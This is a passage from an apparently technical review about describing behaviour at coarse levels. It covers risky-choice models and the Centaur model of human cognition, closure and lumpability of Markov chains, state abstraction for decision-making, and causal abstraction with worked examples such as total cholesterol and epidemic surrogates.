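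The original completeness measure scores a theory using its best-fitting parameter values, even if most of the values it allows would have predicted badly. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes "probabilistic completeness", which counts all the predictions the theory allows, weighted by how probable the theory makes them. A theory with many poorly fitting parameter values therefore gets a lower score.

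### Thirteen thousand choices between gambles

The Zurich lotteries cover a small range of conditions, as Fudenberg and colleagues acknowledge. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) argued that machine learning had struggled to predict decisions mainly for lack of data, and presented a much larger dataset, choices13k, with over 240,000 human judgments on more than 13,000 problems. They also trained networks on choices simulated from psychological theories, then adjusted them on small sets of real choices. These networks predicted better than all earlier models on two benchmarks. A coarse theory is therefore a useful starting point even for a flexible model when there are few examples to learn from.

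In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) used the large dataset to test the theories. A theory like expected utility can fail because its central idea is wrong or because its assumed utility curve is wrong. To tell these apart, they had a neural network find the best-fitting utility curve, but still required its predictions to combine utilities and probabilities as the theory specifies. They did the same for prospect theory, then relaxed the constraints.

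Even with the best curves, the established theories left a large part of the variation unexplained, according to the review *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology*. In expected utility and prospect theory, a gamble's value doesn't depend on the other options. The more accurate model that Peterson and colleagues found drops this assumption. It mixes several versions of the older theories, and the mixture depends on features of the problem such as the largest and smallest outcomes and how widely they vary.

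Prospect theory probably looked nearly complete in Zurich because the students there valued one simple lottery at a time, so there was little context to vary. The theory was accurate there, but over a narrower range of situations than its score of 92% might suggest.

Later work also suggests that context matters. In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026) found that the reasons people gave for their risky choices depended mainly on the structure of the problem and less on the person. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) describes a computer search for short formulas that fit choices13k. The search rediscovered expected utility and prospect theory, but the best formula it found compares the two gambles by the advantages each has over the other. One of its simpler formulas, of the prospect theory type, was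 about as accurate (82.4%) as one of Peterson and colleagues' more flexible neural models (82.33%).

*A Random Rule Model* (Seror, 2026) offers a quite different explanation for the context effects. In its model, people switch between a few simple, parameter-free decision rules, and the problem determines how likely they are to use each one. The model predicts about 10,000 of the choices much better than the neural versions of expected utility and prospect theory, and nearly as well as the most flexible benchmark. If people do choose this way, they have no stable utility function for an agent description to capture. But a model that mixes utility functions can make similar forecasts about the same gambles, so predictive accuracy on this dataset can't decide between the two.

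Some of the patterns the networks learned may reflect the dataset more than people in general. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* compared choices13k with a smaller laboratory study and found that choices13k contained more noise, and that this noise was structured. For example, when one gamble was better than the other by any reasonable standard, people's choices in choices13k were closer to an even split. The most accurate model had learned this noise too. The paper therefore disputes that the model is a general theory of risky choice that would transfer to other datasets.

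### Centaur

Prospect theory covers only choices under risk, not memory or learning. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a single model intended to predict behaviour in any psychology experiment that can be described in words.

Binz and colleagues built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large amount of writing. They rewrote 160 experiments as plain text, including the instructions, what each participant saw and every response. This collection, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by some 60,000 people. They trained Centaur to predict each response from the text before it, and counted only errors on the responses. Llama's own parameters stayed unchanged; the team trained additional ones equal to 0.15% of the original number.

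They tested Centaur on participants left out of its training data, and on experiments that differed more and more from that data. They compared it with Llama before fine-tuning and with cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. The table gives the average log loss per response, converted to bits.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
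| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Slot-machine task with a third option added | 0.61 | 0.89 | 1.41 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 2.38 | 2.77 | none |

The first row means that Centaur typically gave the actual response a probability of about 64%, against 57% for the cognitive models. It beat them in all but one of the experiments that had a cognitive model for comparison. The third row shows a greater difference when the task changed. Centaur still predicted well, while the cognitive model was hardly better than guessing among three options, which has a loss of 1.58 bits.

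In these tests Centaur had access to the participant's earlier responses, so some of its lead may come from picking up individual habits. Binz and colleagues therefore also ran it without human responses, feeding its own choices back to it. In a task with two slot machines, it earned about as much as people do (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored the less familiar machine about as often. In another task, its simulated runs showed the same mixture of learning strategies as a human population. In economic games, it correctly predicted the choices of human players 64% of the time but those of an artificial player only 35% of the time, and people show the same gap.

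### Does Centaur explain anything?

Critics have mostly accepted that Centaur predicts well and have asked what that shows. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) calls Psych-101 a valuable resource but objects that Centaur offers no theory. A theory of memory, for instance, should explain why people forget, and a network with 70 billion parameters does not do that just by predicting their errors.

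A more specific complaint is that Centaur lacks limits that people have. Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues ran their own tests and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from those of humans, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. In the original paper, however, a statistical model based on Centaur's uncertainty explained 87% of the variation in people's response times, compared with 77% for the cognitive models. Both findings can be true. People take longer over decisions that are hard to predict, so a forecaster's uncertainty can track their response times even if the forecaster works nothing like a person.

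Others suspect that Centaur has memorised patterns in the responses without using the description of the task. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reported on research into this possibility in May 2026. One test is to remove the information a person would need to do the task. If the forecasts are still better than chance, the model must be relying on something else. The forecasts would still have some value, since people have habits, and earlier flips helped to predict the next one in the coin experiment. But the result would weaken the claim that Centaur does the task as a person does. Binz and colleagues had not answered Live Science's questions about the newer findings by the time it published.

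Some critics attack a stronger claim than Binz and colleagues' original paper makes. The paper describes turning Centaur into a theory as the next step, and gives an example. In an older experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. The researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule predicted the choices better than the three strategies in the older study, but worse than Centaur. It scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5 on a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better.

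Binz and colleagues then looked for choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not, a method from *Scaling up psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020). In all of these, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the strict tie-breaking rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the score fell to 71.7, as good as Centaur's. Fewer than 100 people took part in the experiment, so the new rule needs testing on other choices. If it holds up, a short description of what people attend to will predict their choices in this task as well as Centaur does.

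## Closure: when the coarse level predicts itself

A macro-level description has closure if its own present and past predict its future as well as the micro-level does. An observer can then keep forecasting without returning to the details. For example, the position and phase of a glider in the Game of Life determine its position and phase at the next step, as long as it doesn't collide with anything.

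### Merging states in a Markov chain

John Kemeny and Laurie Snell gave an exact test for Markov chains in their textbook *Finite Markov Chains* (1960). They called a chain lumpable if one can sort its states into groups so that the sequence of groups is also a Markov chain, with the same transition probabilities wherever the chain starts. To check this, take the table of transition probabilities, in which each row lists the chances of moving from one state to every state. In each row, add up the chances of moving into each group. The chain is lumpable if states in the same group always have the same sums:

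Σ p(k | i) = Σ p(k | j), summing over all k in B, for any i and j in the same group and for every group B

A hypothetical foraging animal has three states: hungry with low fat reserves, hungry with good fat reserves, and searching for food.

| State now | Next: hungry, low reserves | Next: hungry, good reserves | Next: searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, low reserves | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Hungry, good reserves | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
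| Searching | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.3 |

An observer merges the first two states into "hungry". The chance of searching next is 0.9 from one and 0.5 from the other, so the chain fails the test. In the long run, this animal spends a quarter of its time in each hungry state. Someone who knows only that it is hungry should therefore forecast a search with probability 0.7.

When the animal has low reserves, forecasting 0.7 instead of 0.9 adds 0.168 bits to the average log loss. When it has good reserves, forecasting 0.7 instead of 0.5 adds 0.126 bits. Merging the states therefore adds an average of 0.147 bits for each step that starts with a hungry animal.

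If the animal moves somewhere with so much food that its reserves never run low, only the second hungry state remains, and the animal searches half the time. The old forecast of 0.7 is then too high by 0.2, which adds 0.126 bits of loss per step. Refitting the macro-level model to 0.5 removes all of that loss. Refitting would not have helped in the old environment, because 0.7 was already the best forecast possible from "hungry" alone. Merging the two hungry states therefore made the description less accurate in the first environment and narrowed the range of environments where it works without refitting.

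Equal row sums remove both problems. Suppose the first row is 0.3, 0 and 0.7, and the second is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Knowing the animal's reserves no longer improves the forecast, and the 0.7 probability of leaving hunger remains correct however common each hungry state becomes. The two states still differ in which hungry state tends to follow, but that doesn't affect the macro-level forecast. If the new environment changes the transition probabilities themselves, however, the row sums may no longer be equal and the forecast may be wrong.

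### When the macro-level hides what it lacks

In the original table, how long an animal has been hungry doesn't help to work out its reserves. Take 100 animals in each hungry state. At the next step, 30 are hungry with low reserves (10 from the first group and 20 from the second) and 30 are hungry with good reserves (all from the second). The two states are still equally common among the animals that stayed hungry, so the best forecast is still 0.7. The same holds after any number of steps.

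The sequence of "hungry" and "searching" is therefore a Markov chain, even though the micro-level would predict it better. Kemeny and Snell called a chain weakly lumpable if its groups form a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution, and strongly lumpable if they do so for all of them. The row-sum test is for strong lumpability. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* notes that, in general, if the present macro-state predicts as well as the micro-state, the macro-level must be a Markov chain, but the converse does not hold. An observer with only macro-level data from the first environment could not discover that anything was missing without measuring the animal's reserves or observing it in a new environment.

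*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example. A chain has four equally common states, with 1 and 2 grouped as A and 3 and 4 as B. From states 1 and 3 it always moves into A, and from 2 and 4 into B, landing on either state in the group with equal probability. The sequence of As and Bs looks like fair coin flips, so a macro-level forecaster has a loss of 1 bit per step. Someone who knows the current micro-state can predict the next letter with certainty.

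### Causal states

The history often does help, as with the worm off food, whose turning depends partly on when it last ate. Computational mechanics, a theory of how processes store and use information about their past, groups histories into causal states. Two histories belong to the same causal state if every possible future has the same probability after either one.

Rosas and colleagues describe causal states as the coarsest summary of the past that keeps all its information about the future. This makes them a natural starting point for asking how small an agent's model of its world can be. If the worm's turning depended only on the time since its last meal, all histories with the same time since the last meal would form one causal state. Fair coin flips have a single causal state, since no history helps to predict them. Causal states always form a Markov chain, even if the original observations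 do not. The states and the transitions between them make up an ε-machine.

A macro-level that fails the row-sum test can still have closure if predictions can use its history. Suppose a system cycles through a, b, c and d in that order, and an observer records a and b as A and c and d as B. The record is AABBAABB... Either letter can follow an A, but the last two letters always determine the next one, so also knowing the micro-state doesn't improve the prediction.

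### Three kinds of closure

Rosas and colleagues compare this kind of macro-level to software. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, but not on what individual electrons are doing. Rosas and colleagues define three senses in which a macro-level can be self-contained in this way.

Informational closure is the property defined at the start of this section. For every length of forecast,

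I(macro-level past; macro-level future) = I(micro-level past; macro-level future)

Both micro-level and macro-level histories can be sorted into classes by the macro-level future they predict. A macro-level is causally closed if the two sets of classes match one to one, so that every difference in the micro-level past that matters for the macro-level future is also visible at the macro-level.

Computational closure means that one can get the macro-level's causal states by merging causal states of the micro-level. A scientist with a complete model of the micro-level could then simplify that model instead of building a new one from macro-level data.

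Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. If a summary merges two histories that predict different futures, it must blend their forecasts and so loses information, as happened with 0.9 and 0.5. A macro-level that loses no information must therefore keep all such histories apart, as causal closure requires.

They also prove that either of these implies computational closure, provided the macro-state depends only on the present micro-state. A micro-level causal state fixes the probabilities of every micro-level future, and therefore of every macro-level future. Sorting by macro-level futures can therefore only merge these states, and under causal closure the merged states are the causal states of the macro-level.

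The foraging animal shows why the reverse fails. Its micro-level has three causal states, one for each row of the original table, and its macro-level has two, "hungry" and "searching". Merging the two hungry micro-level states gives the macro-level's causal states, so the description is computationally closed. But the macro-level future depends on which of those two hungry states the animal is in, so the description has neither informational nor causal closure.

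All three hold when the merged causal states pass the row-sum test. The proof assumes that the process has stable statistics, can get from any causal state to any other, and doesn't run in a fixed cycle. Computational closure alone guarantees much less. The four-state chain that looks like coin flips has it too, because its macro-level has just one causal state, which merging everything produces. Computational closure can also depend on how common each micro-state is, so a change in the environment can destroy it.

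The word "causal" needs some caution, because all of these definitions use only conditional probabilities. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that causal closure describes what would happen under an intervention only if the micro-level description covers the whole system. Otherwise it is a best guess from the available data.

### Why some systems have closed levels

Rosas and colleagues use the Ehrenfest model of a gas in two connected chambers as one example. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. The micro-level records which chamber each molecule is in, which for 40 molecules gives about a trillion states. The macro-level records only how many molecules are in the left chamber, which gives 41 states.

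If there are 10 molecules on the left and q is 0.5, the number on the left falls by one with probability 0.5 × 10/40, or 0.125, and rises by one with probability 0.375. These probabilities are the same whichever 10 molecules are on the left, so the count passes the row-sum test, and a simulation of the count alone gives exactly the right probabilities.

*Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025) explains such cases by symmetry. If rearranging the micro-states in some way leaves all the transition probabilities unchanged, then grouping the states that can be rearranged into one another gives a closed macro-level. In the gas, swapping any two molecules leaves the probabilities unchanged, and states with the same count differ only by such swaps. If some molecules moved more readily than others, swapping them would change the probabilities, and the count would no longer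 be closed.

The same reasoning applies to people when a model treats them as interchangeable. Rosas and colleagues cite simulations of refugees in which each person leaves a place with a probability that depends on the place. Under certain conditions, the counts of people in each place are closed, and the computation needed to simulate them depends mainly on the number of places. Some models of how opinions spread through a group work similarly.

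Their example closest to an agent is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory. Each neuron is either on (+1) or off (−1), and the connections between neurons store a set of patterns. The network tends to settle into a stored pattern similar to its starting state. Each pattern's overlap with the network's present state is 1 if the two are identical, −1 if they are opposite and near 0 if they are unrelated. A neuron's input is the sum, over all patterns, of its value in the pattern times that pattern's overlap. The overlaps therefore determine the probabilities for the network's next state, and so for the next overlaps. An observer can use them to forecast which memory the network will retrieve without tracking individual neurons.

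Rosas tested the idea on simulated networks of 400 neurons that had stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and mirror image. By symmetry, these networks should have several closed levels. One records only the evidence for each letter, and another also records whether the letter is mirrored. These descriptions predicted their own state 250 steps later substantially better than random coarse-grainings with the same number of macro-states did. Random coarse-grainings are easy to beat, though, and Rosas chose the symmetries by choosing which patterns to store. Applying the theory to recordings from real brains would be much harder, because it requires estimating the causal states of a very large system from limited data.

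### Closed but not useful

A macro-level can be closed and still be uninteresting. For example, a single group containing every micro-state predicts its own future perfectly. A part of the system that is pure noise is also closed, because nothing at the micro-level helps predict it.

A less obvious case is parity, or whether a number is odd or even. Parity was an unpromising way to sort the worm's micro-states, but in some systems it gives a perfectly closed macro-level. Rosas and colleagues consider a ring of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell becomes 1 if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are 1, and otherwise becomes 0. Each old value counts towards three new values, and since three is odd, the parity of the number of 1s in the ring never changes. This parity is only one bit of information, though, and most people who study such a ring would want to know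 something else about it.

Closure therefore shows that a description can do without the micro-level, but not that it is worth having. The review *Emergence* (2025) similarly finds it unclear how these kinds of closure relate to novelty, another common definition of emergence. Effective information is an attempt to measure something more than the absence of loss, and a macro-level can score higher on it than its micro-level.

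Closure rules out most candidate groupings. Ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and a typical grouping of a Markov chain's states isn't lumpable. *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016) points out that for some chains, the only lumpable groupings are keeping every state separate and merging them all.

### Summaries for making decisions

An agent needs a summary of its surroundings that helps it choose actions, and this summary can often contain less information than a forecaster needs. Computer scientists usually model such choices as a Markov decision process. In each state the agent picks an action, gets a reward and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. It tries to maximise its expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t for some γ below 1.

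Bisimulation is the strictest way to merge states in this setting. Two states can merge only if, for every action, they give the same reward and the same total probability of moving into each group. This applies the row-sum test to each action separately and adds a condition on rewards. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) also calls bisimulation "model-irrelevance" abstraction.

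Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, placed it at the fine end of a hierarchy of five criteria. From finest to coarsest, states can merge if they agree on:

1. the reward and the probabilities of what follows, for every action
2. the value of every action, whatever rule the agent follows afterwards
3. the value of every action, if the agent chooses as well as possible afterwards
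4. the best action and its value
5. the best action only

Suppose one patch always leads to a meal worth 5, and another leads to a meal worth 10 or to nothing, with even odds. If every other action also has the same value in both patches, the third criterion merges them and the first does not. An agent that cares only about expected reward loses nothing by treating the patches as the same, but an observer who wants to predict whether the agent will eat needs to distinguish them. So a summary can be ideal for the agent's own decisions without being closed.

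The last criterion can mislead an agent that plans ahead. Digging might be the best action at two patches, one with food worth 10 and the other with food worth 1. An agent that merges them into one state will dig correctly at either. But if it uses the merged state to plan which patch to walk to, it will choose the poor one if that one is slightly nearer.

Even so, a criterion based on the best action has a practical advantage. Jong and Stone note that comparing what follows from each state requires the true model of the environment, which a learner doesn't start with. They propose using easy tasks to find which features are irrelevant to the best action, then ignoring those features in harder tasks.

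Exact agreement between states is rare, so Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, calculated how much an agent can lose by merging states that are only similar. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the values in the third criterion differ by at most ε within each group. If the agent plans with the merged states and then acts in the original environment, then from any starting state

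lost value ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.9, the most any agent can earn is 10. If ε is 0.01, the agent loses at most 2 of this. If ε is 0.05, the bound is 10 and therefore uninformative. At ε = 0 the loss is zero, which agrees with Li and colleagues' result for exact mergers.

When the merged states have similar rewards and transition probabilities instead of similar values, the bound is much looser and grows with the number of states. For 100 states and γ = 0.9, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00006. These bounds cover the worst case, and an agent may lose far less in practice. But they show why small errors in a model matter more when an agent plans further ahead, since it can repeat the error at every step of its plan.

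### Trading detail against prediction

If no useful grouping is closed, an observer has to decide how much predictive information to give up for a simpler summary. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed a way to do this in 1999, which they called the information bottleneck. Let X be the detailed state, Y the future one wants to predict and T a summary of X, which may be noisy. The best summary is the one that minimises

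I(X;T) − β · I(T;Y)

The first term is how much information the summary contains about the state, and the second is how much it contains about the future. β sets how many bits about the state we are willing to keep for each bit about the future.

An observer who knows that the original foraging animal is hungry might keep no record of its reserves, a perfect record, or one that is right 90% of the time.

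| Record of the animal's reserves | Bits recorded | Bits of prediction gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Right nine times in ten | 0.53 | 0.091 |
| Perfect | 1 | 0.147 |

Of these three, keeping no record is best when β is below about 5.8, the noisy record is best from there to about 8.5, and the perfect record is best above that. Other noise levels would fill in the gaps, giving a smooth curve along which recording more improves prediction. Causal states lie at the end of such a curve, where the summary of the past is as small as it can be without losing any predictive power. Rizi similarly treats coarse-graining in general as lossy compression, in which one looks for a few macro-level quantities that describe the system within a chosen tolerance.

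John Wentworth, who researches the theory of abstraction, objects that such a curve leaves out what makes some descriptions special. His example is the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid by its average density and momentum in each small region instead of by its molecules. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) also uses fluid dynamics as its example of a theory that predicts without reference to the level below.

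One could describe the fluid in slightly more detail by adding the skewness, or lopsidedness, of the distribution of molecular speeds in each region. Wentworth argues that predicting changes in the skewness would require still finer statistics, and then perhaps others to predict those. One could also drop the density and momentum of some regions, but neighbouring regions affect each other, so forecasts for the remaining regions would soon become less accurate. On a trade-off curve, these alternatives appear as slightly larger or smaller summaries with slightly better or worse predictions, but only the original quantities are enough to predict their own future values, at least approximately.

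Wentworth is right that the two approaches have different requirements. The information bottleneck takes the future to be predicted as given, and doesn't require that the summary at one moment be enough to work out the summary at the next. An observer who wants to forecast many steps ahead without going back to the micro-level needs a summary that meets this requirement.

Closure still involves trade-offs. The Navier–Stokes equations hold only under certain approximations, so someone has to decide how much error to accept. Researchers who simplify Markov chains face the same decision, and *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* addresses it by scoring how far each grouping is from being lumpable. A system can also have several closed levels. In the network that stored letters, the best level depends on whether the observer cares about a letter's orientation.

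Wentworth expects that the everyday idea of a human as an agent with wants is also one of these special levels, with few close competitors. The experiments on risky choice measured how well people's goals predict their choices, so they don't test this. Closure would require a person's beliefs and goals today to predict their beliefs and goals tomorrow just as well as a full description of their brain and surroundings would.

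## Causal abstraction: right answers under intervention

A macro-level can have closure while a system is left alone and still give wrong forecasts when someone intervenes. Suppose a worm has two sensory neurons, A and B, and an odour that comes and goes at random switches both on or off together. If A is on, the worm turns at the next moment, while B has no effect on its movements. An observer calls the worm "alert" if at least one neuron is on. For an undisturbed worm, "alert" predicts turning perfectly, so recording the neurons separately would not improve the forecast.

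An experimenter then uses light to switch on B while there is no odour. The worm is now alert by the observer's definition, but it doesn't turn. If the experimenter switches on A instead, the worm turns. The effect of making the worm alert therefore depends on whether A or B is switched on. The observer would have found this by applying the row-sum test to all four combinations of A and B, but an undisturbed worm shows only two of them.

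### Total cholesterol

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) describes a real case of this problem. Researchers once thought that total blood cholesterol was an important cause of heart disease, and put patients on diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that more cholesterol led to more heart disease, and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. According to the medical consensus reported in the paper, LDL raises the risk and HDL lowers it, so two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects.

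The total could still look like a good predictor. Suppose a person's risk score is twice their LDL minus their HDL, and everyone in a population has three times as much LDL as HDL. The score is then always 1.25 times the total, so measuring LDL and HDL separately wouldn't improve the forecast.

| Diet | LDL | HDL | Total | Score forecast from total | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 150 | 50 | 200 | 250 | 250 |
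| Raises LDL | 170 | 50 | 220 | 275 | 290 |
| Raises HDL | 150 | 70 | 220 | 275 | 230 |
| Raises both, in the usual ratio | 165 | 55 | 220 | 275 | 275 |

The forecast is right only for the diet that keeps the usual ratio of LDL to HDL. Even if HDL had no effect on the heart, total cholesterol would still be misleading, because the effect of a rise would depend on how much of it came from LDL. Anyone who treats total cholesterol as a cause therefore has to say which diets they mean.

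### The definition

Causal abstraction is a relation between two structural causal models. A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from other variables and from outside influences the model doesn't explain. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant and leaving the other equations unchanged. The worm's equations are A = odour, B = odour and turning = A. An observer who sees that B is on can infer that there is an odour, so A is on and the worm will turn. Switching B on replaces only B's equation, so it provides no information about A.

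The definition needs four ingredients:

1. a fine model, with a list of permitted interventions
2. a coarse model, with its own list
3. a map τ from the states of the fine model to those of the coarse one
4. a map ω from the fine interventions to the coarse ones

Write P_fine(i) for the probabilities of the fine states after intervention i, and P_coarse(j) for those of the coarse states after intervention j. The requirement is that, for every permitted i,

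τ(P_fine(i)) = P_coarse(ω(i))

Intervening in the fine model and then coarsening the result (left) must give the same probabilities as coarsening the intervention and then carrying it out in the coarse model (right).

One theorem in Rubenstein and colleagues' paper says when averages pass this test. Suppose a company advertises in two towns, and each pound it spends in a town brings in £3 of sales there and £1 in the other. A coarse model keeps only average spending and average sales, with the equation

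average sales = 4 × average spending

If the company spends £1,000 in one town and £3,000 in the other, sales are £6,000 and £10,000, which average £8,000. If it spends £4,000 in one and nothing in the other, sales are £12,000 and £4,000, which also average £8,000. The coarse model gives the right answer both times because a pound has the same total effect wherever the company spends it. If a pound spent in one town brought in £4 altogether, and a pound spent in the other only £2, the same average spending could lead to different average sales, as with total cholesterol and heart disease.

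Rubenstein and colleagues also put two conditions on ω. First, every coarse intervention must correspond to at least one fine intervention, so that anyone who can carry out the fine interventions can also carry out the coarse ones. Second, ω must preserve order, which means that if one fine intervention consists of another plus something extra, the same must be true of their coarse counterparts. Without this second condition, a coarse model might represent removing one light bulb from a room as setting a variable to 1, and removing that bulb and another as setting the variable to 0, as if one had to put the first bulb back before removing the second.

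### Closing the loopholes

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, found that this definition is too permissive. If the outside influences on any two models are fixed so that only one state of each model has any probability, and the only intervention allowed is leaving the system alone, then each model counts as an abstraction of the other, even if they describe unrelated systems. Beckers and Halpern therefore require the two routes to agree for every probability distribution over the outside influences. Strong lumpability is stricter than weak lumpability in a similar way, since it must hold for every starting distribution.

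A modeller can also cheat by pairing interventions that don't correspond. Suppose X₂ copies X₁ in one model, and the two are independent in a second. If the only permitted interventions are setting X₁ in the first model and setting both variables to the same value in the second, X₁ and X₂ always end up equal in both. Each model again counts as an abstraction of the other, although X₁ affects X₂ only in the first.

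To prevent this, Beckers and Halpern derive ω from τ. They take all the fine states compatible with a fine intervention and coarsen each one. If the result is exactly the set of coarse states in which certain variables have certain values, setting those variables to those values is the coarse counterpart. Otherwise, the modeller may not use that fine intervention. In the worm, every state with A or B on is an alert state, so switching on either neuron corresponds to making the worm alert. The coarse model fails because the two neurons affect turning differently.

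A third loophole allows a "coarse" model to contain more than the fine one. For example, it could have an extra switch that is always on in practice and would do something arbitrary if it were off. Beckers and Halpern rule this out by requiring every coarse state to correspond to some fine state.

They also define stricter versions. In a strong abstraction, every conceivable intervention on the coarse model must have a fine counterpart. This requirement is sometimes too strict. An object's mass, velocity and height determine its kinetic and potential energy. By the rule above, setting only the mass counts as no intervention on the energies, because velocity and height could still give them any values. But changing the mass of a moving object does change its energy. The description in terms of energy is still an abstraction if the modeller doesn't permit changing the mass by itself.

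A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction that sorts the fine variables into separate groups and computes each coarse variable from its own group. Beckers and Halpern describe 99 voters and a campaign that can run either or both of two advertisements. The coarse model sorts the voters into three groups of 33 who respond alike, and records only each group's vote total and which side wins. It can predict the effect of running an advertisement, but it cannot represent changing one person's vote, because that leaves the group's total undetermined.

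Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps under a few technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) still treats constructive abstractions as central, and as particularly useful for AI models.

### Approximate abstraction

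Few coarse models in science pass an exact test. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, replace the requirement that the two routes agree with a measure of how far apart they can be:

error = max over i and u of d(τ(fine outcome), coarse outcome)

Here i is any permitted intervention, u is any setting of the outside influences, and d is a distance between coarse states. The user chooses d according to what matters to them. An error of zero means the abstraction is exact.

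Suppose each pound of advertising brings in £4 of sales in total in one town and £3.60 in another, and the company can spend up to £10,000 in each. A coarse model might predict average sales per town by multiplying average spending by 3.8. If the company spends £10,000 in the better town and nothing in the other, average sales are £20,000, but the model predicts £19,000. This £1,000 error is the largest possible. If the company spends the same amount in both towns, the error is zero.

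The worst case can be too pessimistic, because people carry out most coarse interventions in a few typical ways. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to 70°F. One could do this by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan will warm the room fairly evenly. They therefore also define an average error, which weights each fine intervention by how likely someone is to use it to carry out the coarse one. By this measure, total cholesterol would be a good variable if nearly every diet raised LDL and HDL in the usual ratio. It would stop being one if a diet or drug that raised only HDL became popular.

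Beliefs raise the same difficulty. Beckers and Halpern begin by asking when a model of beliefs, desires and intentions is a faithful abstraction of a model of neurons. A person can come to believe that it is raining by looking out of the window or hearing it from an unreliable friend, and may be more likely to take an umbrella after looking. A variable that records only whether they believe it is raining will predict well if people usually acquire the belief in the same way, or if how they acquire it makes little difference to what they do.

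### Training a coarse model on interventions

Agent-based simulators track every individual in a population and can be slow to run, so researchers fit faster, coarser models, called surrogates, to their output. In *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators*, Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023) tested whether surrogates need training data that includes interventions.

Their simulator places people on a square grid, where each person is susceptible, infected or recovered. A susceptible person with k infected neighbours out of four catches the disease in one time step with probability

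1 − (1 − α)^k

If α is 0.2 and two neighbours are infected, a susceptible person's chance of infection is 0.36. Infected people recover at random, and recovered people become susceptible again at random. A lockdown sets α to zero for five time steps.

The map τ counts the people in each of the three states. Unlike the count of molecules in the Ehrenfest gas, these counts are not closed, because infected people in a cluster have fewer susceptible neighbours than the same number scattered across the grid. A surrogate that works with the counts can therefore only be approximate. Dyer and colleagues tried three surrogates: the standard equations for such an epidemic, which leave out people's locations; a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time; and a hybrid that passes the equations' output through a recurrent network. Another small network learned ω, which translates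 the simulator's infection and recovery rates into rates for the surrogate.

They trained each surrogate once on runs without lockdowns and once on a mixture of runs with and without lockdowns. They call these "observational" and "interventional" training, though they point out that both involve interventions, since they set the rates and the initial share of infected people from outside in every run. Only the lockdown runs include a change partway through. The table shows the squared error after training without lockdowns divided by the squared error after training on the mixture.

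| Surrogate | Test runs that include lockdowns | Test runs without lockdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 14.2 | 0.71 |
| Hybrid | 5.5 | 0.70 |
| Equations alone | 2.7 | 0.24 |

A surrogate trained only on epidemics without lockdowns predicted such epidemics slightly to considerably better than one whose training included lockdowns, but it was much worse at predicting epidemics with a lockdown. In one example, a lockdown sharply reduced infections in the simulator, while the hybrid surrogate trained without lockdowns predicted that infections would rise for a while and then return to roughly their usual course. A policymaker who relied on that prediction would have rejected a measure that worked in the simulator.

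Dyer and colleagues call the loss of accuracy on runs without lockdowns minor. That is fair for the two surrogates with neural networks, but training with lockdowns more than quadrupled the error of the equations alone, probably because they were too rigid to fit both conditions. The test lockdowns were also of the same kind as those in training, so we don't know from these results how the surrogates would handle a different policy, such as vaccination. And because Dyer and colleagues minimise the average error over interventions, a surrogate with a low average error can still be badly wrong about one of them.

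### Matching any network to any algorithm

To test whether a neural network uses a proposed algorithm to solve a task, researchers can treat the network as the fine model and the algorithm as the coarse one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is uninformative unless researchers restrict the map between the two models.

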